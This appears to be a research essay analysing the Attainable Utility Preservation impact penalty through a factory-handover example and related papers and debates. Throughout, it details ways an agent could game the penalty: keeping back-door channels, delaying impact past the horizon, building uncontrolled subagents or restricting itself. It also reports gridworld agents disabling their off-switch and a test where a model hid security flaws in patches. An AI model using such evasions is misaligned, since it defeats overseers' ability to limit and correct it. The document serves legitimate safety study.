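Suppose the agent builds the factory, holds it for a while and then gives it to the cooperative. One free channel, which works 25% of the time, stays open. The penalty for building is 0.111, as before. At the handover, the agent's average would stay at 0.889 if it did nothing, but falls to 0.822 when it hands the factory over. The difference is 0.067, and dividing it by the new scale of 0.889 gives a penalty of 0.075.

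AUP penalizes losses of ability as well as gains, so the agent receives a penalty both for building the factory and for handing it over, for a total of 0.186λ. The penalty is only 0.111λ if the agent keeps the factory.

When building and handing over are counted separately, a more complete transfer gets a larger penalty. If the open channel works with probability p, the penalty for the handover is 0.1 × (1 − p). An agent that closes every channel gets a penalty of 0.100 for the handover and 0.211 in total, while an agent with a back door that always works gets no penalty for the handover. The agent therefore has an incentive to keep a channel open. When building and handing over count as one action, the penalty is 0.111p, so the agent can lower it by closing channels.

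The agent also gains by delaying the handover, because it discounts future penalties. At γ = 0.996, a handover 100 steps away adds a penalty of 0.050λ instead of 0.075λ, and one that never happens adds none. Raising λ doesn't help, because the total penalty is 0.186λ with the handover and 0.111λ without it. The designer would have to reward the handover with more than 0.075λ of extra task reward, which is about 0.05 at the gridworld default of λ = 0.67 and about 0.68 at λ = 9.

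Alternatively, the designer could count changes in only one direction. If only decreases count, building adds no penalty and the handover adds 0.075, so the agent does best to build the factory and keep it. If only increases count, building adds 0.111 and the handover adds nothing. The agent then loses 0.111λ whether it keeps the factory or gives it away, so any small reward for the handover makes giving it away the better choice.

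If AUP counted only increases in attainable utility, it would not penalize an agent for wrecking machinery it might have used, which is the kind of side effect AUP was meant to prevent. It also would not penalize the agent for shutting itself down, whereas Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it. The own-goal variant, a later version of AUP, is the only one that counts just increases, and it does so for a single goal.

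### Comparing with a world without the factory

With the inaction baseline, handing the factory over lowers the penalty. Compared with an agent that never built the factory, one that built and kept it has a scaled penalty of 0.111, while one that handed it over has only 0.028, since it has a quarter of the gain. These penalties recur at every step for as long as the difference lasts. At γ = 0.996 they add up to about 27.8 for keeping the factory and 7.0 for handing it over after one step.

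A weight of λ = 0.67 would therefore rule out both plans if the reward for building the factory is 1. At λ = 0.1, the weighted penalty would be 2.8 for keeping the factory and 0.7 for handing it over, so only the handover would be worthwhile. A designer who changes the baseline has to choose λ again.

Offsetting undermines this result. Once the agent has collected its reward for building the factory, it can demolish it, leaving the world as if the agent had never acted. At λ = 0.1, the total penalty for this plan is 0.011, far less than for the handover. Turner and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent builds a car and immediately takes it apart.

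The designer can prevent demolition by giving the reward in instalments for as long as the cooperative has a working factory. Instalments of 0.004 per step have a discounted total of 1 at γ = 0.996. Each exceeds the recurring penalty of 0.0028, so the agent does better by leaving the factory standing under the cooperative's ownership.

Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that tears the factory down receives the same penalty, 0.100, as one that gives it away with every channel closed, because it loses the same ability either way. The baseline therefore doesn't encourage demolition, but the formula also doesn't distinguish a destroyed factory from one given away.

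### Looking more than one step ahead

The figure of 0.111 for building applies when doing nothing means giving up the factory for good, for example because the town is offering the land for one day only. If the offer stays open, an agent pursuing an auxiliary goal could do nothing now and build the factory a step later.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this problem with a shutdown example. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the agent is switched on, and the agent will be switched off for good unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250, and waiting is worth 249 because the agent can still disable it at the second step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore 1, although doing so saves the agent from losing all later reward.

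The solution in the gridworld paper is a rollout, which uses a model of the world to simulate several steps of waiting before the comparison. The agent compares waiting throughout with disabling the switch and then waiting. In the first case, the agent is already off when the comparison takes place, so the penalty for disabling the switch is large.

A rollout works here because the chance to disable the switch passes within two steps. It would be much less effective for a factory that the agent could build at any time, because the agent could still start building after nine steps of waiting, the length that Turner and colleagues used. If building takes one step, the agent gains only one step's use of the factory by starting now, and the scaled penalty falls from 0.111 to about 0.0004. If building takes 100 steps, the penalty is about 0.034. An AI that can write a large codebase whenever it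 likes is closer to the factory case than to the town's one-day offer, so AUP would penalize it much less.

Discounting also shrinks the penalty for power that arrives late. Suppose the contract gives the agent the right to take the factory back in 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.996 that right is worth less than 2% of immediate ownership, and the scaled penalty for it is about 0.002. The penalty is the same whether a step is a week, which makes the wait 19 years, or a minute, which makes it less than a day. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, whose method looks a fixed number of steps ahead, lists delaying impact until after that horizon as one way to game the method.

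The same problem affects reliance that grows after the handover. Suppose the designer counts only the agent's present influence on the owners. A message that raises ε, the chance that the cooperative follows the agent's advice, from 0 to 0.01 then adds about 0.001λ to the agent's penalty, and the first 100 messages add about 0.068λ in total. The agent gains by sending any message that brings in more task reward than penalty. With exact Q-values, the penalty for each message is even smaller, because the agent could send the message a step later.

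### When doing nothing hands the factory over

The handover incurs a penalty of 0.075 because the factory stays with the agent unless it acts. A contract could reverse this default by transferring the title and keys to the cooperative on the day the factory opens. If the agent does nothing that day, its average attainable utility is 0.822 and the handover incurs no penalty. If it blocks the transfer, its average rises to 0.889, giving a scaled penalty of 0.067/0.822, or 0.081.

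Such a contract also lowers the penalty for building, provided that the rollout extends past the opening day. Waiting after building then ends with the cooperative holding the factory, so the penalty is 0.028. If the rollout stops before the opening day, the agent still holds the factory at the end and the penalty is 0.111.

| How the designer counts | Build and keep | Build and hand over |
|---|---|---|
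| Stepwise, all changes | 0.111 | 0.186 |
| Stepwise, only decreases | 0 | 0.075 |
| Stepwise, only increases | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Stepwise, all changes, with an automatic handover | 0.109 | 0.028 |
| Inaction from the start, final situation only | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| Inaction from the start, total over all steps | 27.8 | 7.0 |

*(Scaled penalties, to multiply by λ, with one free channel that works 25% of the time.)*

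The agent's penalty is also only 0.028 if it never holds the factory. A builder who works on the cooperative's land and uses its keys has nothing to hand over at the end. The port of Bun was like this, since Anthropic owned the code throughout.

Shutdown works the same way. An agent that prevents a shutdown it expects receives a large penalty. But in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner notes that the agent is also penalized if it switches itself off when a human would have left it on. Turner sums this up as respect for "the expected status quo".

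In another of his examples, the agent at first thinks shutdown is unlikely, then sees the human getting the off-switch ready. From then on, doing nothing means being switched off, so the baseline changes and the agent lets it happen. An agent with a factory would behave similarly. If it expects the owners never to come for the keys, the penalty for handing them over unprompted is 0.075λ. Once the manager arrives with a locksmith, there is no penalty for standing aside, and the penalty for barring the door is 0.081λ.

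Owners who want the factory should therefore take it, or arrange beforehand for it to pass to them, instead of waiting for an AUP agent to offer it. They also need an agent that looks far enough ahead, because a one-step comparison would give almost no penalty for barring the door now if the agent could still bar it a moment later.

### Whether a later action can cancel an earlier one

Turner's 2018 version deliberately penalizes each step separately. For each action in a plan, it compares following the plan through that action with stopping just before it, waiting out the remaining steps in both cases. It then adds up the sizes of the changes. Since the sizes are never negative, no later action can reduce the total, and Turner presents this as a proof that the agent can't offset what it has already done. Past penalties also still count whenever the agent plans to act again.

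Turner acknowledges that cutting a plan into finer actions can raise the penalty but never lower it. In the eight-state example, before scaling, the change from start to finish is 0.022, while the changes for building and handing over add up to 0.156. Scoring the whole plan at once would remove the discrepancy, but Turner objects that this would make the agent inconsistent over time, since it would judge a half-finished plan differently than it did at the outset.

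The strict rule also protects against interruption. Turner wants the measure to penalize any plan that would have a large effect if somebody switched the agent off halfway through. An agent might build a factory intending to give it away, but before the handover it might lose power or its designers might change its goals. In one of Turner's 2018 tests, the agent had to cross a dog's path. It waited until near the end of its plan because stopping in the dog's way would have had a lasting effect.

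Daniel Filan objected to the rule when Turner published the post. He said an AUP agent would treat building a nuclear reactor and then adding the safety features very differently from building the safety features first. He argued that a good measure should allow safe plans that have unsafe beginnings. Turner replied that a low-impact agent should have a low impact at every stage, and that letting it offset its effects would require somebody to judge which ones deserve offsetting. He thought the agent could usually reach the same end another way, such as by building a self-driving car that needs only one action to start instead of driving a passenger itself. Filan pointed out that such a car would be harder to interrupt than the agent.

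Rohin Shah also doubted that the ban on offsetting was desirable, though his reasons differed from Filan's. Shah's main concern was whether an AUP agent could do anything useful. He observed that a constant penalty large enough to forbid every action would satisfy almost all the requirements on Turner's list.

Building a factory to give it away is the kind of plan Filan had in mind. The post also lists among its open questions that some low-impact plans start with high-impact steps. The 0.111 penalty for building is reasonable, because the agent controls the factory until the handover and could change its mind. The extra 0.075 is harder to defend as a measure of power, since the agent incurs it by giving power up, though it has some value in discouraging irreversible actions. If the agent has picked the wrong recipients, nothing else in the formula counts against the gift.

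An automatic handover clause avoids the extra penalty, but only because the agent arranges in advance to reduce a later one. Turner calls this *ex ante* offsetting and regards it as a way to game the measure. His proposed remedy, intent verification, penalizes any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its own goal than doing nothing would. Signing the clause would pass this check if the agent's task is to provide the cooperative with a factory, but not if the task is only to get a factory built.

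### The gridworld tests

The experiments on baselines are old and small. For the paper on conservative agency, Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, in which an agent could move in four directions or stand still for at most 20 steps. In most of them it earned 1 for reaching a goal square. The experimenters subtracted 2 from a hidden score if the agent caused the side effect the world was designed to test. These side effects were permanently pushing a crate into a corner (Options), bumping into a person (Damage), disabling the agent's own off-switch (Correction), returning a rescued vase to the conveyor belt (Offset) and stopping a pallet on its way to a person (Interference).

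Turner and colleagues trained the agents for 6,000 episodes with the default 30 random goals, and the agents moved at random for the first 4,000. They averaged the learning curves over 50 trials. They also tested versions with one design choice changed, and relative reachability, an older method that penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach.

| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP (stepwise, all changes, nine-step rollout) | none |
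| AUP with a one-step comparison | Correction |
| Starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| Inaction baseline | Offset |
| Only decreases count | Correction |
| Relative reachability | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

The failures match the reasoning about baselines. With the inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. With the starting-state baseline, it stopped the pallet. The one-step version disabled its off-switch unless λ was above 1.

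At that weight the one-step agent also stopped finishing its tasks. Reaching the goal square ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary Q-value to zero and incurred a penalty of exactly λ. The agent's net reward for success was therefore 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67.

None of the versions counted only increases, and none of the worlds contained anything the agent could build and pass on. Offset is the closest to a handover, because the agent creates something of value and then has a reason to destroy it. The people in Damage and Interference were scripted objects that couldn't own a vase, refuse a request or sell anything. The tests therefore provide no evidence about persuasion or purchase, though they do support the claim that a poor baseline leads to the behaviour the formula predicts.

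### One random goal in SafeLife

The 2020 follow-up by Turner and colleagues used SafeLife, a set of worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent earned reward for growing grey cells or removing red ones, and the experimenters measured how much it disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored. The agent trained with a stepwise penalty, but the experimenters measured side effects against inaction from the start, comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed if the agent had never been there.

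The network that supplied the single auxiliary goal learned from 100,000 steps of random exploration. This version of AUP dropped the scaling term, and Turner and colleagues compared it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells, easy | 28% | higher |
| Growing cells, more green cells | 63% | lower |
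| Removing red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Growing cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

Turner and colleagues also tested an agent that lost reward for every difference from the starting state. In the three worlds where nothing moved by itself, it avoided side effects well, and in two of them it did better than AUP. Where new cells appeared at random, it usually wandered and earned nothing, which is the weakness of the starting-state baseline on a larger scale.

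The results were sensitive to the settings. Raising λ made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made it stop moving entirely. The results with four or eight auxiliary goals surprised Turner and colleagues, because in the gridworlds more goals had reduced side effects without hurting the task. Neither SafeLife nor the gridworlds included owners.

### Overseers in place of attainable utilities

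*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, presents the most recent descendant of the method. It adds a third limitation to the two already mentioned (the need for optimal Q-values and the arbitrary λ), which is that the original method offers no guarantee about how often the agent will do something bad. The new method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces each Q-value with a score from an overseer, which can be a smaller AI model or any other rule that produces a number. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a cautious default action.

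The weight λ then changes after every decision:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will accept, $\ell_t$ is 1 if the last action turned out badly and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, one bad outcome raises λ by 0.285, and 19 good ones bring it back down. The paper proves that the average rate of bad outcomes approaches α or less, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default action is always harmless and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it.

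The main test is closer to a handover than the earlier experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems, using a different amount of effort for each patch. On average, half of the most thorough patches came from an agent instructed to hide a security flaw in them. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The least thorough patch served as the default.

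| Method | Patches with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method's rates stayed within 1.1 percentage points of its targets under four different choices of default. In a second test, on a text adventure game, setting a target of 15% reduced ethical violations from 21.5% of steps to 12.7% without reducing the reward.

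But the overseers judge what the agent proposes and don't measure what it could do afterwards. If they can't tell a clean codebase from one with a back door, the controller can meet its target only by raising λ until the agent rarely hands over anything except the default. Limiting the average rate of flaws also gives only a weak guarantee that the agent has lost access. At α = 0.05, 15 of the 300 patches contained a hidden flaw. If all 15 had gone into the same cooperative's codebase, a single flaw that let the agent back in would have been enough to keep the channel open.

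## Random goals compared with the agent's own goal

An agent with a back door into an asset can use it for any purpose, but human owners may agree to some requests and refuse others. A cooperative that gladly makes pumps for the town might refuse almost anything else the agent asked for. A penalty based on random goals mostly reflects how the owners would respond to requests in general, even though the agent will mostly make requests that serve its one task.

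### A gain that the auxiliary goals miss

In 2020 Turner, writing as TurnTrout, pointed out that agents usually gain power to do better at their own goals. If a designer penalizes general gains in ability, the best remaining plans may be those that advance the agent's own goal without changing its measured ability on the auxiliary goals.

His example reuses the survival goal from the shutdown case, which rewards every step the agent is switched on. He considers this a good proxy for power, since an agent that collects resources or avoids shutdown improves its chances of survival. But a very capable agent could build a machine that infers from its behaviour which goal it is pursuing. Whenever the agent pursues survival, the machine limits its chances of survival to what they were at the start. The agent's measured ability to survive never changes, so it loses no reward, and it can gain as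 much power as it likes for its actual task.

Owners can have the same effect without anyone building a machine. Suppose the agent's task is to supply the town with pumps. Its workshop makes a few, which earns the agent 0.5 per step, and a factory making pumps would raise this to 1. The cooperative that owns the factory always makes pumps when the task calls for them, but it grants only 2% of the requests that would serve a random goal.

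By the rule for a free channel, the average gain on the random goals is 0.02 × 0.089, or 0.0018, and the scaled penalty is 0.0022. At λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.0015 of its reward, but its ability at the task doubles from 0.5 to 1, as it would if the agent owned the factory.

This version of the example assumes that the owners can tell which goal the agent is pursuing. But an agent whose random goal favours pumps could claim to be working on the task. If the owners can't tell that this is false, pumps are available under every goal. The agent then has at least five situations to choose from, and the scaled penalty rises nearly 20-fold, to 0.043.

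The penalty can be tiny even when the agent can lie, if it already has many abilities. If it could reach 100 situations unaided, adding pumps would change the best available score for only one random goal in 101, and the average gain would be about 0.0001. With the default sample of 30 goals, there is a 74% chance that the pumps would affect none of the scores. For a capable AI with cooperative owners and a narrow task, this case seems more realistic.

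A designer could add the task reward to the sample as a thirty-first goal. In the original example, with four unaided situations and owners who grant 2% of random requests, the scaled penalty then rises from 0.0022 to 0.023. The penalty still barely reflects the task's gain because it averages that gain with the results for the other 30 goals.

### Using the task reward as the measure

Turner's solution was to drop the auxiliary goals and measure only the agent's ability to earn the task reward R, so any increase in that ability shows up in the measure. He reached the final form of this own-goal variant after four changes.

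The first version uses the agent's own reward, R, as the auxiliary goal in the ordinary formula. Suppose the town offers land for the pump factory for one day only. At γ = 0.996, building is worth about 249.5 to the agent and doing nothing is worth 125. The scaled penalty is about 1.0, compared with 0.0022 when the auxiliary goals are random.

The second change removes the immediate reward from the penalty. A Q-value includes the reward for the current step, so the first version would penalize the agent for receiving it. Turner compares only what the agent can attain from the next state onwards. He credits Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, with noticing that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to get as much reward as it can one step at a time.

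The third change replaces the scale. The old scale gives a more capable agent a smaller penalty for the same gain, but Turner thinks the last gains are the dangerous ones. An agent might get from 50% to 90% of the maximum by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Getting from 90% to 99% probably means taking power away from people. He instead divides by the difference between the best available action and doing nothing.

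The change of scale matters a great deal when an opportunity stays open. If the agent could build the pump factory a step later, waiting would lose it only 0.5 of later reward. The penalty would be 0.002λ under the old scale and 1.004λ under the new one. The new scale measures how close an action comes to the best one available, however small the difference between that action and doing nothing.

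The fourth change counts only increases. Cautious plans often involve passing up chances to earn R, and Turner didn't want to discourage them. The final formula is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[V^*_R(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s''\sim T(s,\varnothing)}[V^*_R(s'')],\;0\big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here T(s, a) gives the probability of each next state after action a. The numerator is the increase in attainable task reward compared with doing nothing, and the penalty rarely exceeds λ by much. If doing nothing is the best action, the denominator is zero, and under Turner's rule the agent does nothing.

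The agent actually maximizes the penalized reward, so someone might worry that its ability to earn that could soar while its ability to earn R stayed flat. Turner shows that this is impossible. The penalty is never negative, so every plan earns at most as much penalized reward as task reward, and therefore

$$V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s)\le V^*_R(s)$$

for every state. Preventing the right-hand side from rising puts a ceiling on the left. The left-hand side can still rise until it reaches that ceiling, which Turner mentions in a footnote as an assumption that doesn't seem to him a big problem.

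His only test was in Correction, the off-switch gridworld. With the final formula, the agent disabled its switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, compared with 1 or lower for the ordinary one-step version. He left open whether the formula would encourage the mild behaviour he wanted in more complex environments.

### The penalty for delivering what the town ordered

The own-goal variant catches the selective owners, but it can also penalize an ordinary delivery. Suppose the town asked for pumps, the agent builds the factory and hands it over as one action, and the cooperative makes pumps because it wants to. The agent can't give the cooperative orders or enter the building. The agent's attainable task reward still doubles, because R depends on how many pumps the town has and not on who makes them.

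The table uses the one-day offer and assumes the agent could also keep the factory. It leaves out any changes the owners make to the agent's surroundings, which would add to the penalty on random goals.

| What happens | Attainable task reward afterwards | Own-goal penalty, to multiply by λ | Random-goal penalty, to multiply by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 125 | 0 | 0 |
| It keeps the factory and makes pumps | 250 | 1.004 | 0.111 |
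| Closed handover, owners make pumps | 250 | 1.004 | 0 |
| Closed handover, owners make pumps with a 50% chance | 187.5 | 0.502 | 0 |
| Closed handover, owners make only tents | 125 | 0 | 0 |

The variant gives the same penalty for keeping the factory as for handing it to people who use it as planned. The agent can reduce the penalty only by choosing owners who are less likely to make what the town ordered.

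If building takes one step, this makes little difference to what the agent does. The factory adds about 124 to its discounted reward, so only a λ above 124 would stop it. But if building takes 100 steps, each step is the best action available and incurs a penalty of about λ. The penalties add up to 83λ, while the later reward is worth only 84. At any λ above about 1.01, the agent does better not to build the factory.

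Rewarding the agent once, when the cooperative accepts the factory, removes the penalty for the delivery itself, since the formula ignores immediate reward, but the 99 steps before it are still penalized. With a single reward of 1, the agent would refuse the job at any λ above about 0.008.

Turner suggested starting with a large λ and lowering it slowly until the agent does something reasonably helpful. He argued that this avoids catastrophe if the penalty for catastrophic plans is at least, say, ten times the penalty for the most impactful plan the designer wants. In the pump factory case, keeping and giving away get the same penalty, so there is no such margin between them.

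A designer could measure the agent's own contribution by taking what it would earn with its best plan and subtracting what it would earn by doing nothing forever. After a handover to owners who make pumps, both figures are 250, so the contribution is zero. If the agent keeps a factory that stands idle without it, doing nothing earns only 125, so the contribution is 125. This separates the two cases, but the contribution would also be zero for a factory run by a second AI that the agent had built.

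Turner later said that the final formula penalizes an agent for moving towards its objective, and that he had come to think a penalty on average ability gives more sensible incentives. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses five separate terms, including deference, a low-impact term based on AUP and a bounded task reward. It ranks them so that no gain on a lower term can make up for a loss on a higher one. This stops the agent from trading impact for task reward, but the low-impact term would presumably still miss owners who help only with the task.

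### An agent that restrains itself

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had designed impact measures, argued that an agent could escape the penalty by building a subagent, a second agent that acts on its behalf. His *Appendix* on how a subagent could get powerful uses a gridworld with a long corridor and a blue button that the agent wants to press. Special squares beside the corridor would give the agent a permanent ability to teleport, which represents great power. The single auxiliary goal rewards standing on a red button that the agent can reach only by teleporting.

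An agent working alone avoids the penalty by zigzagging down the corridor so that it is always two moves from the nearest special square. But it could also build a subagent out of nearby parts. The agent's distance from the special squares stays the same during construction, so the penalty is zero. The agent then does nothing forever, which also has no penalty under the stepwise baseline, while the subagent walks to a special square, teleports and presses the blue button.

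*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong's longer treatment, adds that the first agent can escape the penalty only by giving up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey its orders, giving an order would be one of the first agent's available actions, and its attainable utility would include everything the subagent could do.

The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so Armstrong claims more generally that an agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions, even without a subagent. In one of his examples, an agent prevents itself from turning while it walks, so it can pass close to a forbidden button without becoming more able to press it.

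He also found that the trick doesn't work in reverse. With an inaction baseline, an agent that gave its only pair of legs to an independent subagent would receive a penalty for the abilities it lost. The part of the original penalty that counts losses is therefore harder to evade through subagents, but the own-goal variant leaves that part out.

Turner accepted the problem early on, writing in a comment on the shorter post that the agent could make the formal measurement of its power stop tracking its actual power. He called this the main open challenge for impact measures. The own-goal variant was partly his answer. He argued that if a subagent keeps the agent's ability to earn R at its old level, the agent has gained nothing for its task and so has no reason to build the subagent.

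Turner printed Armstrong's reply in an appendix, and a commenter called Ofer had anticipated it. The reply relies on timing. Suppose building a subagent is close to the best plan for R. The agent programs the subagent so that, if finished on schedule, it spends one turn restraining the agent and then pursues R. If finished a turn late, it pursues R immediately. Either way, work on R starts on the same turn. Continuing to build is therefore worth the same for R as pausing, so the comparison with a no-op shows no increase at any step.

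A handover contract could do the same thing by stating, for example, that the cooperative will start production a week after an on-time delivery, or immediately if the delivery is a week late. During construction, the own-goal penalty would then not reflect the agent's gain, though a lawyer might read the clause as ordinary flexibility.

Turner conceded that the problem remained after all his other improvements, which he considered weak evidence that it was harder than the ones he had solved. Armstrong added that the fundamental issue was an agent's freedom to restrict its own future actions. Turner basically agreed and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive.

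### Owners and subagents

The agent doesn't program a cooperative as it would a subagent. An agent that builds a subagent can specify in advance how the subagent will respond to anything the agent might do, including changing its own goal. The members of a cooperative that receives a factory already have their own plans. They may stop making pumps, and they can refuse a request that helps with the agent's task as easily as one that serves a random goal.

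The difference shrinks if the agent chooses the owners. Suppose that 2% of the groups in the region would help with the agent's task and refuse everything else. If the agent can survey 50 groups before deciding, there is a 64% chance that at least one fits. By choosing that group, the agent would get roughly what Armstrong's agent gets by programming. The town can prevent this by naming the recipients before the agent starts work.

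A commenter on Armstrong's longer post observed that the AUP penalty "does not distinguish between humans and sub-agents". Armstrong's escape works only if the agent doesn't control the subagent, and a transfer is real only if the agent doesn't control the owners. A successful escape and a handover that closes every channel of control can therefore both have a penalty of zero.

A designer also cannot easily add a term for what other agents could do. In Armstrong's example, an agent might send a boulder, rather than a robot, rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and much the same is true of a subagent with a fixed program. A rule that covered subagents would need to distinguish machines from decision-makers.

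People who know the case can more simply check whether the owners have ever turned down something that would have helped the agent's task. Such refusals are good evidence that the agent hasn't designed or captured the owners. A lack of refusals proves little, since owners who wanted pumps from the start would have had no reason to refuse.

### Whether reward describes a goal

The argument for the own-goal variant depends on the designer knowing the agent's goal. Turner wrote in a 2020 post that this was the easy part, because the designer supplies the reward function R. He has since added a warning to the post that treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception.

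He explained why in 2022, again writing as TurnTrout. In the training he discusses, which uses reward to adjust a neural network directly, a reward makes the computations that came before it more likely to recur. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to care about rubbish, bins or something else that accompanied them. The process does not guarantee that it will care about the reward.

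In a later essay, TurnTrout stands by the claim that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings. He admits he was wrong to argue that an agent couldn't learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. Language models already have the concept before this stage begins. He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that an AI will pursue reward for its own sake. As evidence against this possibility, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

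If Turner is right, the own-goal penalty could measure the wrong ability. An agent trained to supply pumps might have learned to seek the manager's praise. After the handover, the cooperative could stop making pumps and praise the agent much more readily, and the formula would show no gain. The objection is weaker for an agent that explicitly plans to maximize a written reward, as the definitions of attainable utility assume every agent does. Turner expects AIXI, a theoretical agent of that kind, to pursue its reward.

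## What the penalty leaves out: the power the owners gain

Random auxiliary goals and the task reward both measure what the agent can bring about, but not what the owners can do with the factory, which may be far more than they could do before. In 2020 a commenter on Turner's illustrated account of AUP asked whether the method also limits people's power. The commenter wrote that if an AI invents a great new solar cell, its owner becomes richer and more powerful at other people's expense, which AUP seemed to forbid. The commenter thought this restriction sounded good but worried that people would then build AIs without the penalty.

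Turner replied that idealized AUP "doesn't directly penalize gaining power for the user". He added that AUP doesn't forbid anything, since the agent can accept a little extra power if the task is worth it. He thought that whether the agent has an indirect reason to limit the user's power depends on how one idealizes the method.

### Why useful work is possible

People want a factory or a solar cell because it lets them do more. If the penalty counted the owners' gains, it would be largest for the most useful products. AUP leaves those gains out, so when building and handing over count as one action, a closed handover scores zero however large the factory is.

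Another commenter asked whether an agent that reads a materials science textbook before designing the solar cell has already gained too much power. Turner said it depends on how much power the reading adds compared with other plans.

The first commenter also guessed that AUP agents would be good at making open-source products, since nobody gains at anyone else's expense. Turner's reply undercuts this guess because the agent can still use code it has published. It would therefore be penalized more for publishing a program than for handing it over privately and losing its own copy.

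Turner expected AUP agents to be uncompetitive at many tasks but competitive at limited ones, such as construction and perhaps answering questions. He also thought that impact measures impose a steep "alignment tax", meaning that developers must give up a lot to make an AI safe and so have a reason to cut corners.

The same omission makes a low score uninformative about the owners. Unless the owners' choices affect the agent's own prospects, a closed handover scores zero whether the cooperative supplies the whole town with pumps, leaves the machines to rust or makes weapons. In the same discussion, Turner wrote that the danger from a powerful agent "comes with the change in who has power". A handover changes who has power, but the penalty measures only the change in the agent's power.

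The penalty can also miss harm that the agent does directly. A commenter described an AI health assistant whose badly written objective scores highest when the patient is dead, because a dead patient can't get sick. Killing the patient wouldn't increase the AI's power, so a penalty only on increases in power wouldn't discourage it. Turner answered that he was concerned with catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, and agreed that the agent might still do bad things.

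### Shah's objections

In 2018, Turner set aside a version of the penalty based on changes in what people can attain. Shah thought this version would be a bad measure, because an AI that avoided such changes would never help people. He expected the penalty based on the agent's own abilities to have the same fault, to the extent that those abilities stand in for people's.

In the eight-state example, suppose ten people live in the town, and each can reach four situations of their own, as the agent can. If a factory makes all four of its products for everyone, each person's average attainable utility rises from 0.800 to 0.889. The human version of the penalty, which applies to changes in people's abilities, would then penalize the agent 0.111λ for providing these products to everyone, exactly as much as ordinary AUP penalizes it for keeping the factory to itself.

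Shah's broader claim was that no impact measure can be independent of anyone's values, prevent every catastrophic plan, and still leave the AI able to do something useful. He said he hadn't proved this, but he wanted any new proposal to explain why the argument didn't apply to it. Turner thought the claim was premature, since he had worked on AUP for two months and people had been wrong before about what impact measures couldn't do.

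One of Shah's examples is close to a handover. He doubted that any impact limit would let an AUP agent design a robot to care for elderly people while ruling out every catastrophic plan, partly because people might use the design to work out how to build a dangerous AI. The penalty would reflect that disaster only if the agent foresaw it and it changed what the agent itself could achieve.

In another example, people want von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves from material they find, but can't build them without an AI. Shah argued that an AUP agent couldn't build them either. He anticipated a workaround, a narrow AI that only makes probes and places them outside its own control, but he thought this would fix only the one example and wouldn't show that the AI can generally do what people want. Turner replied that he thought an AUP agent could build the probes, though he hadn't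 yet published his reasoning.

Nobody receives the probes, unlike a factory handed over with every channel closed. A cooperative can stop its production line, but perhaps nobody could recall a probe. The AUP penalty for the finished result could be near zero in both cases, because it depends on whether the agent has lost control, not on whether anyone else has gained it. The formula therefore doesn't measure whether the owners can decide, exclude and refuse, which are the three tests of a real transfer.

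Shah also pointed out that an AUP agent couldn't stop an asteroid or an alien takeover, even if it knew that people wanted it to. Turner accepted a similar limit in 2020, writing that AUP impedes good agents as well as bad ones and that nobody should ask such an agent to secure humanity's future by itself.

### What disapproval costs the agent

Turner's main answer to Shah was that people's values still influence the agent through their approval. People can still switch off an agent that hasn't gained power over them, and the penalty on losses gives it a reason to avoid acts that would make them do so. Turner called these approval incentives.

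In the eight-state example, suppose the agent gives the factory to someone its operators distrust, and this creates a 10% chance that the operators immediately and permanently shut the agent down. Every goal's attainable utility falls by 10%, so the scaled penalty is 0.100 even though every channel into the factory is closed. The penalty for keeping the factory is only slightly higher, at 0.111.

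The effect is weaker for an agent that keeps the factory. The same 10% risk raises its scaled penalty only from 0.111 to 0.131. For many goals, the expected loss from shutdown cancels part of the gain from the factory, because the formula combines the two before taking the absolute value. Disapproval therefore adds five times as much to the penalty for a closed handover as to the penalty for keeping the factory.

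The incentive also depends on who controls the switch. If the factory's new owner does, the agent has a reason to please the owner, and the neighbours' objections don't matter. The incentive weakens if people discover misuse late. A 10% risk of shutdown 1,000 steps away adds only about 0.002 at γ = 0.996, so misuse that takes years to come to light would hardly affect the agent's choice of owner.

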